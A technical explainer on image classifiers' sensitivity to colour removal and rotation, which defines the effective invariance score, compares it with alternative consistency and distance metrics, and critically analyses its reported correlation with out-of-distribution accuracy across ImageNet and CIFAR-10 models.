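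| Oxford Flowers | 102 | 92.0 → 16.9 | 97.4 → 64.8 | 97.5 → 78.8 |

STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, so the fairly small drop in accuracy on STL-10 is a rough guide to what CIFAR-10 classifiers might lose, although STL-10 images are larger. On birds, the network trained from scratch kept only a fifth of its accuracy. Singh and colleagues found a similar pattern with three other architectures and concluded that the dataset matters more than the architecture.

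Another test swapped the red, green and blue channels, which keeps shapes and textures but gives objects the wrong colours. Accuracy on birds fell to 6.0%, half the same network's accuracy on grey images. It fell further because wrong colours mislead a network that relies on colour, rather than just removing information.

### Which ImageNet classes depend on colour

*Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* compares, for each type of object, GoogLeNet's results on the original ImageNet validation images with its results on grey copies and on copies rotated by a quarter turn. Removing colour affected food most, lowering the score for dishes by 67 points, for fruits by 60 and for vegetables by 43. The network often mistook the food for tableware, containers, fungi or fish. Wheeled vehicles lost only 3 points, and seats and electronic equipment lost nothing. These objects come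 in many colours, so colour was of little use for recognising them in training.

The strawberry class shows how this happens inside GoogLeNet. Four internal detectors responded strongly to strawberries. The most important one responded to red objects, two to dots and bumps, and the last to natural objects with a triangular outline. Neither grey strawberries nor unripe ones in full colour activated the red detector, so the network often misclassified both.

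Accuracy also fell for some classes that should be recognisable without colour. It dropped by 84 points for lifeboats, which people can easily recognise by shape, and by 58 points for tennis balls. Most lifeboats in the training images were the same colour, and GoogLeNet had come to depend on it. The changed predictions reveal a weakness here, because a lifeboat painted another colour could cause the same error. The probe does not distinguish them from changed predictions for green snakes, where the colour was needed.

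The quarter turn affected almost the opposite classes. Vehicles lost 55 points and buildings 50, while many kinds of fruit and vegetable hardly changed. A model's average stability under one transformation is therefore a poor substitute for its stability under the other, and both averages depend on the mix of classes in the test set. Deng and colleagues found a stronger link between grayscale invariance and accuracy on ImageNet-R, perhaps because colour is a less reliable guide in paintings and toys than in photographs.

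### Training that includes grey images

An ordinary network loses accuracy on grey images because they lack the colour it uses as evidence and because few of its training images were grey. Geirhos and colleagues (2018) found that only about 1% of the ImageNet photographs in the categories they studied were grey.

The flower results show how much the second reason can matter. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network on flower images with colour jitter and random channel swaps, then finished its training on ordinary colour images. It classified 85.4% of grey flower images correctly, compared with 64.8% for the network without these steps. Grey photographs must therefore contain most of the information needed to tell the flowers apart. Both networks scored about 97% on colour images, so networks with similar accuracy in colour can differ greatly in their sensitivity to colour.

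On birds, the same training raised accuracy on grey images from 31.0% to 45.4% but lowered accuracy on colour images from 77.4% to 71.5%. A developer who chose between these two networks by their stability on grey images would probably pick the one that is less accurate on colour images.

Networks can also learn from grey images alone. Geirhos and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 on each of several kinds of altered image, including grey ones, and each network beat human observers on the kind it was trained on. In face recognition, *What's color got to do with it?* (2023) found that models trained on grey images performed about as well as models trained on colour images.

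Some widely used training recipes already convert some images to grayscale. In contrastive training, a network receives two altered copies of each unlabelled image and learns to give them similar features, and different images different ones. Two crops of one photograph usually share their colours, so the network could match them by colour without learning much about the objects. SimCLR, an influential contrastive method from 2020, prevents this by changing the colours at random and turning each copy grey with a probability of 20%. The recipe for DINOv2 has a similar step. By contrast, OpenAI trained the original CLIP with random crops as the only alteration.

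For a model trained in this way, the grayscale probe tests something its developers explicitly trained for. A high score may then reflect that training more than an ability to handle unfamiliar images, and comparing it with the score of a model without such training is unfair. The score may still be imperfect, since developers often add the final classification layer later and train it on colour images. The 150 ImageNet models in Deng and colleagues' study learned mainly from labels, other models' predictions or both, so their results provide little evidence about contrastive models. Some of the 150 did train with AutoAugment, whose image alterations include strengthening and weakening colour.

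### Colour in newer vision models

There is less evidence on how much accuracy recent models lose when colour is removed. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests versions of CLIP and DINOv2 on nine common alterations, none of which removes colour. The closest are changes to brightness and contrast, which lowered a CLIP classifier's ImageNet accuracy from 68.4% to 66.3% and 67.3% respectively, and a DINOv2 classifier's from 86.6% to 85.7% and 86.4%. But a darker strawberry is still red, so these small drops don't measure how much the models rely on colour.

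Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, tested whether an encoder's features still reveal an object's typical colour after colour is removed from the picture. They collected pictures of 708 kinds of object, each with one of ten typical colours, and converted them to grey. They also evened out the brightness of each picture so that a pale grey could not reveal that an object was typically yellow. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the typical colour from the features and tested it on kinds of object it had not seen.

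Using the best layer of each of five encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, the classifier predicted the right colour for 40 to 44% of the objects in grey pictures. Always choosing the most common colour would have scored 14%. Scores on colour pictures were 33 to 40 points higher, so most of the classifier's success on those pictures came from visible colour. To check that no trace of a picture's original colour survived the conversion to grey, Chen and colleagues converted pictures of objects recoloured in unusual ways. From the features of these grey versions, the classifier could predict the object's typical colour but not the false one.

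An encoder can therefore supply some of the missing information from what it has learned about objects. This may help a classifier keep its prediction on a grey image, but the experiment did not test that directly. Object recognition also got worse without colour, though it remained well above chance.

Chen and colleagues also asked three vision-language models, Molmo, mPLUG-Owl and PaliGemma, about the grey pictures. When asked the object's colour, the models correctly answered grey for only 15 to 23% of the objects, but they named 53 to 61% of the objects correctly. As with questions about rotation, describing the alteration and recognising the object are separate abilities. Chen and colleagues did not report how often the models could name the same objects in colour, so the loss in accuracy from removing colour is unknown.

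## Turning pairs of predictions into an invariance score

To compare classifiers, a tester has to reduce thousands of predictions from a rotation or grayscale probe to one number per model. The simplest score is the share of images whose predicted class stays the same. Deng and colleagues object that this share ignores the classifier's confidence, so they include confidence in their score, effective invariance (EI).

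### Effective invariance

Let a be the classifier's confidence on the original image and b its confidence on the transformed one. For this pair of predictions,

EI = √(a × b) if the predicted class is the same
EI = 0 if the predicted class is different

The square root of the product is the geometric mean of the two confidences. A model's score on a test set is the average EI over all images. For rotation, the score is the mean of the separate averages for 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

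Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "cat" with a confidence of 0.90, and then sees the three rotated copies:

| Rotation | Predicted class | Confidence | EI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | cat | 0.40 | √(0.90 × 0.40) = 0.60 |
| 180° | dog | 0.70 | 0 |
| 270° | cat | 0.625 | √(0.90 × 0.625) = 0.75 |

The rotation score for this photograph is (0.60 + 0 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.45. It would be the same if the photograph showed a fox, because the formula doesn't use the correct label. The confidence in "dog" doesn't matter either, since any change in the predicted class gives zero.

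The formula is meant to score a model as highly invariant only if it predicts the same class both times with high confidence. Using the geometric mean rather than the ordinary average seems to matter little. In the first version of their paper, from July 2022, Deng and colleagues mention a preliminary experiment in which the ordinary average had a similar effect. For confidences of 0.90 and 0.40, the ordinary average is 0.65 and the geometric mean is 0.60. The gap is larger for very unequal pairs, such as 0.90 and 0.10, which give 0.50 and 0.30.

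A model's average EI is the product of two quantities:

average EI = (share of predictions that stay the same) × (average of √(a × b) over those predictions)

In the cat example, two thirds of the predictions stay the same and their average confidence is 0.675, which again gives 0.45. Because confidence is at most 1, EI can never exceed the share of unchanged predictions. A low EI also doesn't reveal which of the two quantities is low. For example, EI is 0.45 both for a model that keeps 90% of its predictions at an average confidence of 0.5 and for one that keeps 50% at an average confidence of 0.9.

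The score drops abruptly to 0 when the top class changes. If a classifier gives "cat" 0.46 and "dog" 0.44 for both the original and the rotated image, EI is 0.46. If rotation swaps the two probabilities, EI is 0, although each changed by only two percentage points. Near ties like this make EI unreliable for a single image, but they matter less in an average over 50,000 images.

### Other ways to score the same predictions

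**Prediction consistency** is 1 if the predicted class stays the same and 0 if it changes. Its average is the share of unchanged predictions, which is two thirds for the cat.

**Consistency with confidence difference** also gives 0 when the class changes. When the class stays the same, the score is

1 − |a − b|

The three rotated cats score 0.50, 0 and 0.725, an average of 0.41. This formula measures how much the confidence changes, regardless of its level. A classifier that predicts "cat" with a confidence of 0.20 both times gets a perfect score of 1, but its EI is 0.20.

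**L2 distance** uses the probabilities of all K classes. If these are p₁ to p_K for the original image and q₁ to q_K for the transformed one, the distance is

√((p₁ − q₁)² + … + (p_K − q_K)²)

It is 0 for identical probabilities and 1.41 when the classifier is completely certain of two different classes. A smaller distance means more invariance.

**Jensen-Shannon divergence** is another distance between the two lists of probabilities. One first averages them, m_i = (p_i + q_i)/2, and then measures how far each list lies from the average:

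JS = ½ Σ p_i ln(p_i / m_i) + ½ Σ q_i ln(q_i / m_i)

It runs from 0 for identical lists to ln 2, about 0.69, for lists that share no class.

**Accuracy difference** is the accuracy on the original images minus the accuracy on the transformed ones. Computing it requires labelled images. Gains and losses can also cancel out. If rotation turns 10% of a model's predictions from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right, the difference is zero even though at least a fifth of the predictions changed.

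**Neighbourhood invariance (NI)** comes from Ng, Hulkund and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance*. The tester makes several altered copies of an image, adds the untouched original, and classifies all N of them:

NI = (number of copies that receive the most common predicted class) / N

For the upright cat and its three rotated copies, three of the four predictions are "cat", so NI is 0.75. The upright image counts the same as the rotated copies, so NI would still be 0.75 if the classifier called the upright image "cat" and all three copies "dog". Prediction consistency would be 0 in that case.

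Ng and colleagues made ten randomly altered copies of each image instead of using quarter turns. They shifted the image, erased patches, flipped and cropped it, or applied RandAugment, a standard mixture of alterations. The choice of alteration matters because the altered image must still show its class. For digits, flipping and cropping gave a score that fell as accuracy rose.

With only one altered copy, as in the grayscale probe, NI is 1 when the two predictions agree and ½ when they differ. Its average is then (1 + prediction consistency) / 2, so NI and prediction consistency rank models the same way. The rankings can differ only when there are several altered copies.

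Unlike EI, NI leaves out confidence, because Ng and colleagues argue that scores based on a model's numerical outputs become unreliable on shifted data, where calibration is often poor. A score based only on predicted classes also works when the user cannot see the model's probabilities. Hendrycks and Dietterich gave a similar reason for leaving probabilities out of their stability measures.

### Four cases that separate EI from a distance

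Deng and colleagues begin their case for EI by comparing it with Jensen-Shannon divergence on four illustrative pairs of predictions. Higher EI means more invariance, as does lower divergence.

| Predictions on the two images | EI | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Same class, high confidence | 0.630 | 0.076 |
| Same class, low confidence | 0.112 | 0.019 |
| Different classes, high confidence | 0 | 0.665 |
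| Different classes, low confidence | 0 | 0.029 |

By Jensen-Shannon divergence, the classifier is more invariant when it predicts the same class with low confidence (0.019) than with high confidence (0.076). EI reverses this order. The divergence is harder to defend in the bottom row, because its value there (0.029) indicates more invariance than in the top row, even though the predicted class changed in the bottom row and stayed the same in the top row.

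This happens because an unsure classifier spreads its probability over many classes, and two such spread-out predictions are close together even if their top classes differ. L2 distance has the same problem. If a three-class classifier's probabilities change from (0.36, 0.34, 0.30) to (0.34, 0.36, 0.30), the predicted class changes, but the distance is only 0.03. A change from (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) keeps the predicted class but has a distance of 0.37.

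One of the published EI values, 0.112, is too low for the figure that illustrates it. The figure shows four classes, and the largest of four probabilities that sum to 1 is at least 0.25, so EI must also be at least 0.25 when the predictions agree. Either the figure leaves out some classes, or the published values are products without the square root, in which case the correct values would be 0.79 and 0.33. The order of the two values is the same either way.

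The bottom row is a good reason to check the predicted class. The comparison between the top two rows is more debatable. Both pairs are invariant in the ordinary sense that the predicted class stays the same, and the unsure classifier's probabilities moved less. Calling the confident classifier more invariant is a choice about how to define the word. It also makes EI a mixture of stability and confidence, and confidence may be related to accuracy for reasons unrelated to rotation or colour.

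### Which score follows accuracy most closely

A more practical test is whether the scores correlate with accuracy across many models. *Supplementary Document for On the Strong Correlation Between Model Generalization and Invariance*, the supplement to the final paper, reports this for rotation, using the main study's 150 ImageNet and 90 CIFAR-10 models. The table gives Pearson's r followed by Spearman's rho for the ImageNet test sets. Only rho is available for the last three rows.

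| Test set | EI | Consistency | Consistency with confidence difference | L2 distance | Accuracy difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 0.929 / 0.927 | 0.957 / 0.973 | 0.956 / 0.980 | −0.775 / −0.834 | −0.862 / −0.904 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.928 / 0.846 | 0.882 / 0.870 | 0.880 / 0.856 | −0.074 / −0.053 | −0.172 / −0.172 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.915 / 0.897 | 0.767 / 0.801 | 0.730 / 0.745 | 0.473 / 0.462 | −0.131 / −0.147 |
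| ImageNet-A | 0.910 / 0.778 | 0.885 / 0.765 | 0.865 / 0.722 | −0.084 / −0.001 | −0.356 / −0.257 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.934 | 0.848 | 0.934 | −0.164 | 0.006 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.927 | 0.787 | 0.910 | 0.190 | 0.625 |
| CINIC-10 | 0.905 | 0.637 | 0.883 | 0.265 | 0.550 |

For L2 distance and accuracy difference, a useful r would be close to −1, because a smaller value of either measure means higher invariance. Both measures do fairly well on the ImageNet validation set but fail elsewhere. On ImageNet-Sketch, r for L2 distance is 0.473, which has the wrong sign, since models whose probabilities changed more tended to be more accurate. A likely reason is that a weak model, unsure about every sketch, gives flat probabilities that change little when the sketch is rotated.

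Accuracy difference has a similar flaw. A model with 2% accuracy on a hard test set can lose at most two percentage points, so it looks very stable. On CIFAR-10.1, rho is 0.625, which again suggests that the more accurate models lost more when the images were rotated.

The comparison with prediction consistency is much closer. On the ImageNet validation set, consistency correlates with accuracy more strongly than EI does, by both r and rho. On ImageNet-R, EI has the higher r but consistency has the higher rho, so EI's relationship with accuracy is closer to a straight line, while consistency ranks the models slightly better. EI is a little ahead on ImageNet-A. Among the ImageNet test sets, EI has a clear advantage only on the sketches, where r is 0.915 for EI and 0.767 for consistency.

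Some of these gaps are too small to mean much. If we treat the 150 models as independent, a rough 95% interval around EI's rho of 0.846 on ImageNet-R is 0.79 to 0.89, and consistency's 0.870 is well inside it. Many of the models are closely related, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The gap on ImageNet-Sketch is too large to dismiss this way.

On the CIFAR-10 test sets, EI has a much higher r than plain consistency, but consistency with confidence difference almost matches EI and ties with it on the original test images. This is probably because CIFAR-10 classifiers are often almost certain about upright images, so a is close to 1. Then 1 − |a − b| is close to b and EI is close to √b, so both depend mostly on the confidence on the rotated image. On ImageNet-Sketch, a is often far below 1, and the two formulas can give quite different scores. Including the confidence difference lowers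 consistency's r there from 0.767 to 0.730, probably because an unsure model's confidence barely changes when the image is rotated.

The published ImageNet results for Jensen-Shannon divergence need some caution. In the main paper, Deng and colleagues report r and rho of −0.861 and −0.905 on the validation set, −0.173 and −0.172 on ImageNet-R, 0.131 and 0.148 on ImageNet-Sketch, and −0.297 and −0.257 on ImageNet-A. Apart from the signs on ImageNet-Sketch and one value for ImageNet-A, these are almost identical to the supplement's results for accuracy difference. Two such different measures should not agree to the second or third decimal place on several test sets, so one set of results may carry the wrong label. In the CIFAR-10 results, which don't have this problem, Jensen-Shannon divergence has a rho of 0.088 on the original test set, 0.270 on CIFAR-10.1 and 0.334 on CINIC-10, which is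 no better than L2 distance.

### Giving changed predictions different scores

EI is zero whenever the predicted class changes, however confident the predictions are. A classifier that switches from "cat" at 0.95 to "dog" at 0.95 scores the same as one that switches with both confidences at 0.35. In the supplement, Deng and colleagues therefore try a modified EI that uses the negative Jensen-Shannon divergence when the class changes. Of the two illustrative pairs with different classes, the confident one scores −0.665 and the low-confidence one −0.029.

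| Test set | Rho for EI | Rho for modified EI |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 0.927 | 0.972 |
| ObjectNet | 0.975 | 0.937 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.846 | 0.764 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.778 | 0.575 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.897 | 0.422 |

The modification helps on the validation set and hurts on every OOD set, most on the sketches. A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose a weak model changes its prediction on 90% of the sketches, but its probabilities are so flat that the average divergence is only 0.03. On the other 10%, its average EI is 0.2. Its modified score is 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.03 = −0.007. A stronger model changes its prediction on 60% of the sketches, with an average divergence of 0.5, and has an average EI of 0.7 on the other 40%. Its modified score is 0.4 × 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.02, slightly below the weak model's. With ordinary EI, the weak model scores 0.02 and the stronger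 one 0.28.

The crude zero is therefore useful on hard test sets, where many predictions change and a model would otherwise benefit from being unsure. It is still a choice that happened to work on these test sets. Deng and colleagues describe EI as a starting point and acknowledge that they designed it around only four cases.

### Adding more angles

The supplement also tests larger sets of angles, made by adding randomly chosen ones to the original three. Spearman's rho between EI and accuracy rises each time:

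| Test set | 3 angles | 5 angles | 7 or 9 angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 0.927 | 0.936 | 0.948 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.846 | 0.860 | 0.874 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.778 | 0.807 | 0.814 |

The size of the largest set is unclear. The text describes seven angles and lists the four new ones as 38.4, 134.2, 194.0 and 340.7 degrees, but the table is labelled "9 rotation". Seven is more likely, since the four new angles bring the total to seven. The caption also places the experiment in the CIFAR-10 setup, although all three test sets belong to ImageNet.

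Using seven angles instead of three raises rho by only 0.02 to 0.04 and doubles the number of predictions per image from four to eight. On the validation set, plain consistency with three angles reaches 0.973, higher than EI with the largest set of angles.

The source of the gain is also unclear. Using more angles makes the average for each image more precise, but the new rotations also blur the image and leave empty corners, so the score partly measures how well a model handles that damage. Testing several sets of random angles, or right-angle rotations with blur added, could distinguish these explanations.

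When Ng and colleagues increased the number of copies per example from 2 to 100, counting the untouched original, NI's correlation with accuracy rose only slightly. The number of test examples mattered more, and correlations weakened as they shrank the test set from 2,000 examples to 10. They ran both checks on classifiers of written product reviews, so the results may not carry over to images. If they do, a tester who can run only a limited number of predictions would do better to add pictures before adding angles.

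### What confidence adds and how it can mislead

Prediction consistency counts all unchanged predictions equally, however confident the model is, whereas EI falls as confidence falls. Taking confidence into account helps most on test sets where models are often unsure. A weak model can give the same label to a sketch and its rotated copy simply because it tends to assign unfamiliar images to the same class. Such agreement gets a low EI only if the model's confidence is low, so a classifier that always predicts "cat" with full confidence has a perfect EI of 1.

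The same feature makes EI sensitive to overconfidence. Doubling all of a classifier's scores before the softmax step leaves the highest score highest, so its predictions, accuracy, consistency and NI don't change, but its confidences go up. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.67, while scores of 4, 2 and 0 give 0.87. If the classifier has these scores on both the original and the rotated image, its EI rises from 0.67 to 0.87 although it has not become any more stable or accurate. As the multiplier grows, all confidences approach 1 and EI approaches plain prediction consistency.

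Weighting by confidence can reverse the order of two models. A model that keeps 80% of its predictions at a typical confidence of 0.60 has an EI of 0.48, while one that keeps only 70% at a confidence of 0.95 has an EI of about 0.67. EI may well give the better order if the second model's confidence is justified, but prediction consistency gives the better order if that model is merely overconfident. Both scores use the same predictions, so a tester can compute both without running the models again and look more closely at models that the scores rank differently.

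The training recipe can cause such differences. Some of the 150 ImageNet models used label smoothing, which trains a network towards a probability somewhat below 1 for the correct class and so tends to lower its confidence. This may partly explain why plain consistency does better than EI on the validation set, but Deng and colleagues did not test it. Before computing EI, one could use labelled ID images to rescale each model's outputs so that its confidence matches its accuracy on them. But the correction may not hold on the OOD images, where many calibration methods work less well.

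If confidence carries much of the information in EI, the transformed image may not be needed. The first version of the study by Deng and colleagues tested this by scoring each model by its average confidence, and concluded that this score did not correlate strongly with accuracy. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) later found more mixed results when it ranked 180 ImageNet classifiers, 90 vision-language models and 65 CIFAR-10 networks by average confidence alone. Rho was 0.862 on ImageNet-Sketch, not far below the 0.897 for EI in the earlier study, although the pools of models differ. It was 0.709 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.833 on CIFAR-10.1. On CIFAR-10 images with heavy noise it was only 0.049, so average confidence was almost useless for identifying the better models.

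The same study points out that a model can be confident and still predict only a few of the classes. Checking a second image does not necessarily reveal this, because the model may confidently assign both images to the same favoured class. EI would then be high because of the model's bias towards that class rather than its invariance.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tests what altered copies of an image add to confidence when the aim is to spot individual mistakes. Kalita and Singh applied six mild alterations to each image: rotation, noise, blur, JPEG compression, brightness and contrast. Their consistency score is the average of the share of altered copies that keep the original prediction and 1 minus the average change in confidence. They compared this score with the confidence on the original image using the area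 under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5.

On clean images, plain confidence was better on average for every family of models. For convolutional networks with their pretrained layers left unchanged, the consistency score was 0.057 lower and took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

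A short argument explains why the altered copies added so little. Let γ be the lead of the predicted class over the runner-up, measured in the scores before softmax. An alteration changes the K scores by d₁ to d_K, and the overall size of the change is D = √(d₁² + … + d_K²). For a rival to overtake, its score must gain at least γ on the leader's. The most efficient way is for the leader to fall and the rival to rise by the same amount, D/√2 each, which closes a gap of √2 × D. A prediction can therefore change only if

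γ ≤ √2 × D

For example, with a lead of 3, D must be at least 2.12. The lead can be computed from the original image alone, so the altered copy can add information only through D. Among images with a similar lead, Kalita and Singh found that D predicted mistakes with an AUROC of 0.515, hardly better than guessing.

The altered copies were more useful where confidence was misleading. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, the consistency score did better than the lead, and the benefit grew with the classifier's overconfidence. The benefit did not extend to kinds of shift that were absent from the data used to fit the combination. The consistency score also distinguished clean images from ones that an attacker had changed slightly to fool the classifier, with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. An AUROC below 0.5 means the classifier tended to be more confident on the attacked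 images than on the clean ones.

These results concern single images and mild alterations, whereas EI compares whole models and uses quarter turns, which change a network's scores far more. They are still relevant to choosing between EI and plain consistency. On familiar images, confidence contains information about mistakes that a count of changed predictions discards, but the count can be safer on noisy or manipulated images, where confidence is least reliable.

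## Correlation across many models on one test set

A model-centric comparison runs many models on one test set and checks whether the more invariant models are also more accurate. Deng and colleagues did this with effective invariance (EI) for 150 ImageNet models on nine test sets and for 90 CIFAR-10 models on three. Accuracy rose with EI on every test set for both rotation and grayscale, with a Pearson's r of at least 0.835 and a Spearman's rho of at least 0.703. How informative these correlations are depends partly on which models were included and how much they differed.

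### The 150 ImageNet models

All 150 models come from TIMM, a public library of pretrained image models. All were trained or fine-tuned on the standard ImageNet training set, but they differ in their additional training data.

| Group | Models | Additional training images | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 | None | VGG, ResNet, DenseNet, EfficientNet |
| Semi-supervised | 15 | Large unlabelled collections, such as YFCC100M | SSL-ResNet, SWSL-ResNet |
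| Pretrained on more data | 35 | ImageNet-21K, JFT-300M or Instagram pictures | BiT, BEiT, the largest ConvNeXt networks |

In teacher-student semi-supervised training, a teacher network predicts the classes of unlabelled images and a student network is trained on those predictions. The architectures include convolutional networks, vision transformers and a few networks, such as MLP-Mixer, that use neither convolution nor attention layers.

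The list of models in *Supplementary Document for On the Strong Correlation Between Model Generalization and Invariance* is slightly short. The standard group has 93 entries, with two models listed twice, so the three groups together contain 141 different names. The gap is probably too small to matter much, but anyone who repeats the study from the list will use a slightly different set of models.

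### How to read the plots

Each plot has one point per model, with average EI on the horizontal axis and logit-scaled accuracy on the vertical one. Deng and colleagues fit a straight line to the scaled values by robust regression. Ordinary least squares penalises a model by the square of its distance from the line, so a single distant model can tilt the line a lot. Robust regression limits this. In the best-known version, by the statistician Peter Huber, whose work the supplement cites, the penalty for a distance e depends on a cut-off k:

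penalty = e²/2 if |e| ≤ k
penalty = k|e| − k²/2 if |e| > k

With k = 1, a model four units from the line adds 3.5 to the total instead of 8.

The plots also show a 95% band around the line. To compute it, one draws 150 models at random from the pool, with replacement, and refits the line, repeating this 1,000 times. The band shows how precisely the data determine the line, not how close individual models lie to it. Pearson's r is not robust to outliers, so a model can strongly affect r but have little or no effect on the line.

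For rotation on the ImageNet validation set, r is 0.929, so a straight line accounts for 86% of the variance in scaled accuracy (0.929² = 0.86). The scatter around the line has a standard deviation 0.37 times that of the whole pool (√(1 − 0.86) = 0.37). If the pool's accuracies centred on 80%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logit scale, about two thirds of the models with a predicted accuracy of 80% would score between 77% and 83%.

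Rho is easier to interpret when converted to the chance of picking the better of two models. If EI and accuracy follow a joint normal distribution, the model with the higher EI is the more accurate one in about 88% of random pairs when rho is 0.927, and in 79% when rho is 0.778. The chance is lower for two models of similar accuracy, because many random pairs are easy to rank, such as a small phone network and a large transformer.

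### Results on the ImageNet test sets

The table gives the values printed in the plots, with the ObjectNet results from the supplement. The three versions of ImageNet-V2 are listed from hardest to easiest.

| Test set | Rotation r | Rotation rho | Grayscale r | Grayscale rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 0.929 | 0.927 | 0.868 | 0.831 |
| ImageNet-V2, closest to the originals | 0.938 | 0.943 | 0.900 | 0.876 |
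| ImageNet-V2, middle version | 0.921 | 0.926 | 0.865 | 0.824 |
| ImageNet-V2, most readily selected | 0.927 | 0.932 | 0.888 | 0.856 |
| ObjectNet | 0.982 | 0.975 | 0.964 | 0.951 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.928 | 0.846 | 0.940 | 0.900 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.915 | 0.897 | 0.841 | 0.825 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.910 | 0.778 | 0.880 | 0.703 |

Two of the paper's descriptions don't match its plots, though neither error changes the overall result. The text swaps the grayscale values for the validation set and ImageNet-V2, giving 0.900 for the first and 0.868 for the second. A caption puts every rotation rho above 0.875, but the plot for ImageNet-R shows 0.846.

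Rotation EI correlates with accuracy about as strongly on ImageNet-V2 as on the validation set. Average accuracy differs by about 14 points between the easiest and hardest versions of ImageNet-V2, but r only varies between 0.921 and 0.938, so a moderate change in difficulty seems to have little effect on the correlation.

The correlations for both the rotation and grayscale probes are strongest on ObjectNet. Deng and colleagues don't explain why. ObjectNet's household objects lie in random poses, which might make stability under rotation matter more there, but this wouldn't explain the grayscale result, because colour has nothing to do with pose.

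They do offer an explanation for ImageNet-R, the only set in the table where grayscale has a higher correlation than rotation: colour is a less reliable guide in its artworks and toys. This is plausible, but it can't be the main reason why grayscale correlations vary between test sets, because the correlation is even higher on ObjectNet, which contains ordinary colour photographs.

Grayscale EI has its lowest r in the table, 0.841, on ImageNet-Sketch, and here the probe barely tests invariance at all. Its images are black-and-white sketches, and a pixel that is already grey keeps its value in the conversion. The classifier therefore sees the same image twice, predicts the same class with the same confidence a, and gets

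EI = √(a × a) = a

Grayscale EI averaged over the sketches is the model's average confidence. Its rho of 0.825 is close to the 0.862 that a later study found for average confidence on ImageNet-Sketch with a different pool of models. The 0.825 is hard to reconcile with the remark in the first version of Deng and colleagues' paper that average confidence doesn't correlate strongly with accuracy, unless many of the sketches contain some colour.

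The same thing may happen to a lesser degree on other test sets. If removing colour changes fewer predictions than a quarter turn does, grayscale EI will depend more on raw confidence, which varies with the training recipe as well as with accuracy. That could be one reason grayscale correlations are mostly lower, although nobody has tested it on these models.

### Very hard test sets and the effect of a few strong models

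Deng and colleagues report that 83 of the 150 models score below 20% on ImageNet-A and on ImageNet-Blur, the heavily blurred validation images. The correlations still look high. On ImageNet-A, r is 0.910 for rotation and 0.880 for grayscale, and on ImageNet-Blur it is between 0.90 and 0.92 for both.

The plots are less orderly than these values suggest. Most of the standard models form a cloud at low accuracy, while many of the models trained on more data lie well away from it and roughly follow a line. A high r can come largely from the gap between these two groups.

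To see how, suppose a share p of the models is strong and the rest are weak, and that EI and accuracy are completely unrelated within each group. Let both groups have the same spread on each axis, and let D be the distance between their centres, measured in units of that spread and equal on both axes. Then

r = p(1 − p)D² / (1 + p(1 − p)D²)

With 67 strong models and 83 weak ones, p is 0.447 and p(1 − p) is 0.247. If the centres of the two groups are three units apart, r is 0.69. It rises to 0.90 at six units and approaches 1 as the distance grows, even though EI doesn't help in choosing between two models from the same group.

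Rho has a ceiling in this situation, because ranks don't record how far apart the groups are. Once every strong model outranks every weak one on both measures, moving the groups further apart changes nothing, and rho stays at

rho = 3p(1 − p)

which is 0.74 for groups of 67 and 83. A score that could only tell whether a model was above or below 20% would therefore reach a rho of 0.74. On ImageNet-A, EI reaches 0.778 with rotation and 0.703 with grayscale, so it ranks the models about as well as that very crude score. On ImageNet-Blur, rho is between 0.85 and 0.88 for both transformations, which is clearly better and suggests that EI also ranks models within the groups.

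The comparison doesn't prove that EI fails to rank the weak models on ImageNet-A. EI probably places some models on the wrong side of the 20% mark, but partly correct ordering within the groups offsets those errors. A separate rho for the 83 weak models would settle this, but Deng and colleagues don't report one.

ImageNet-A has a further problem at the bottom of the scale. It contains only images that two ResNet-50 networks got wrong, so very similar networks score close to zero. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) reports 0.03% for the original ResNet-50, or about two of the 7,500 images, and 1.85% for another ResNet-50 with ordinary training. Their validation accuracies are almost the same (76.2% and 75.8%), but on ImageNet-A the logit scale puts them as far apart as 50% and 98%. One such point can noticeably lower r, while rho uses only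 the model's last-place rank.

### The 90 CIFAR-10 models

The CIFAR-10 models range from LeNet, a small early convolutional network, to EfficientNet. The supplement lists only about 60 of the 90 models and doesn't explain why the rest are missing. Deng and colleagues trained some of the models with publicly available code and downloaded others already trained.

| Test set | Rotation r | Rotation rho | Grayscale r | Grayscale rho |
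|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.948 | 0.934 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.936 | 0.927 | 0.913 | 0.899 |
| CINIC-10 | 0.917 | 0.905 | 0.835 | 0.860 |

The correlation is just as strong in the CIFAR-10 pool, whose networks learned only from the CIFAR-10 training images. This answers the objection that the 50 ImageNet models trained on extra images could produce much of the ImageNet correlation by themselves, since those models tend to be both more accurate and more invariant. A very weak network such as LeNet could still inflate r, but one model out of 90 has little effect on rho, which is above 0.9 for rotation on all three test sets.

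The two OOD sets are a fairly mild test. Models rank almost the same on CIFAR-10.1 as on CIFAR-10. CINIC-10 is harder, but its full test split includes 20,000 CIFAR-10 images. If Deng and colleagues used that split, as their description suggests, part of the CINIC-10 correlation repeats the one for CIFAR-10. Results on the other 70,000 images alone would be more informative.

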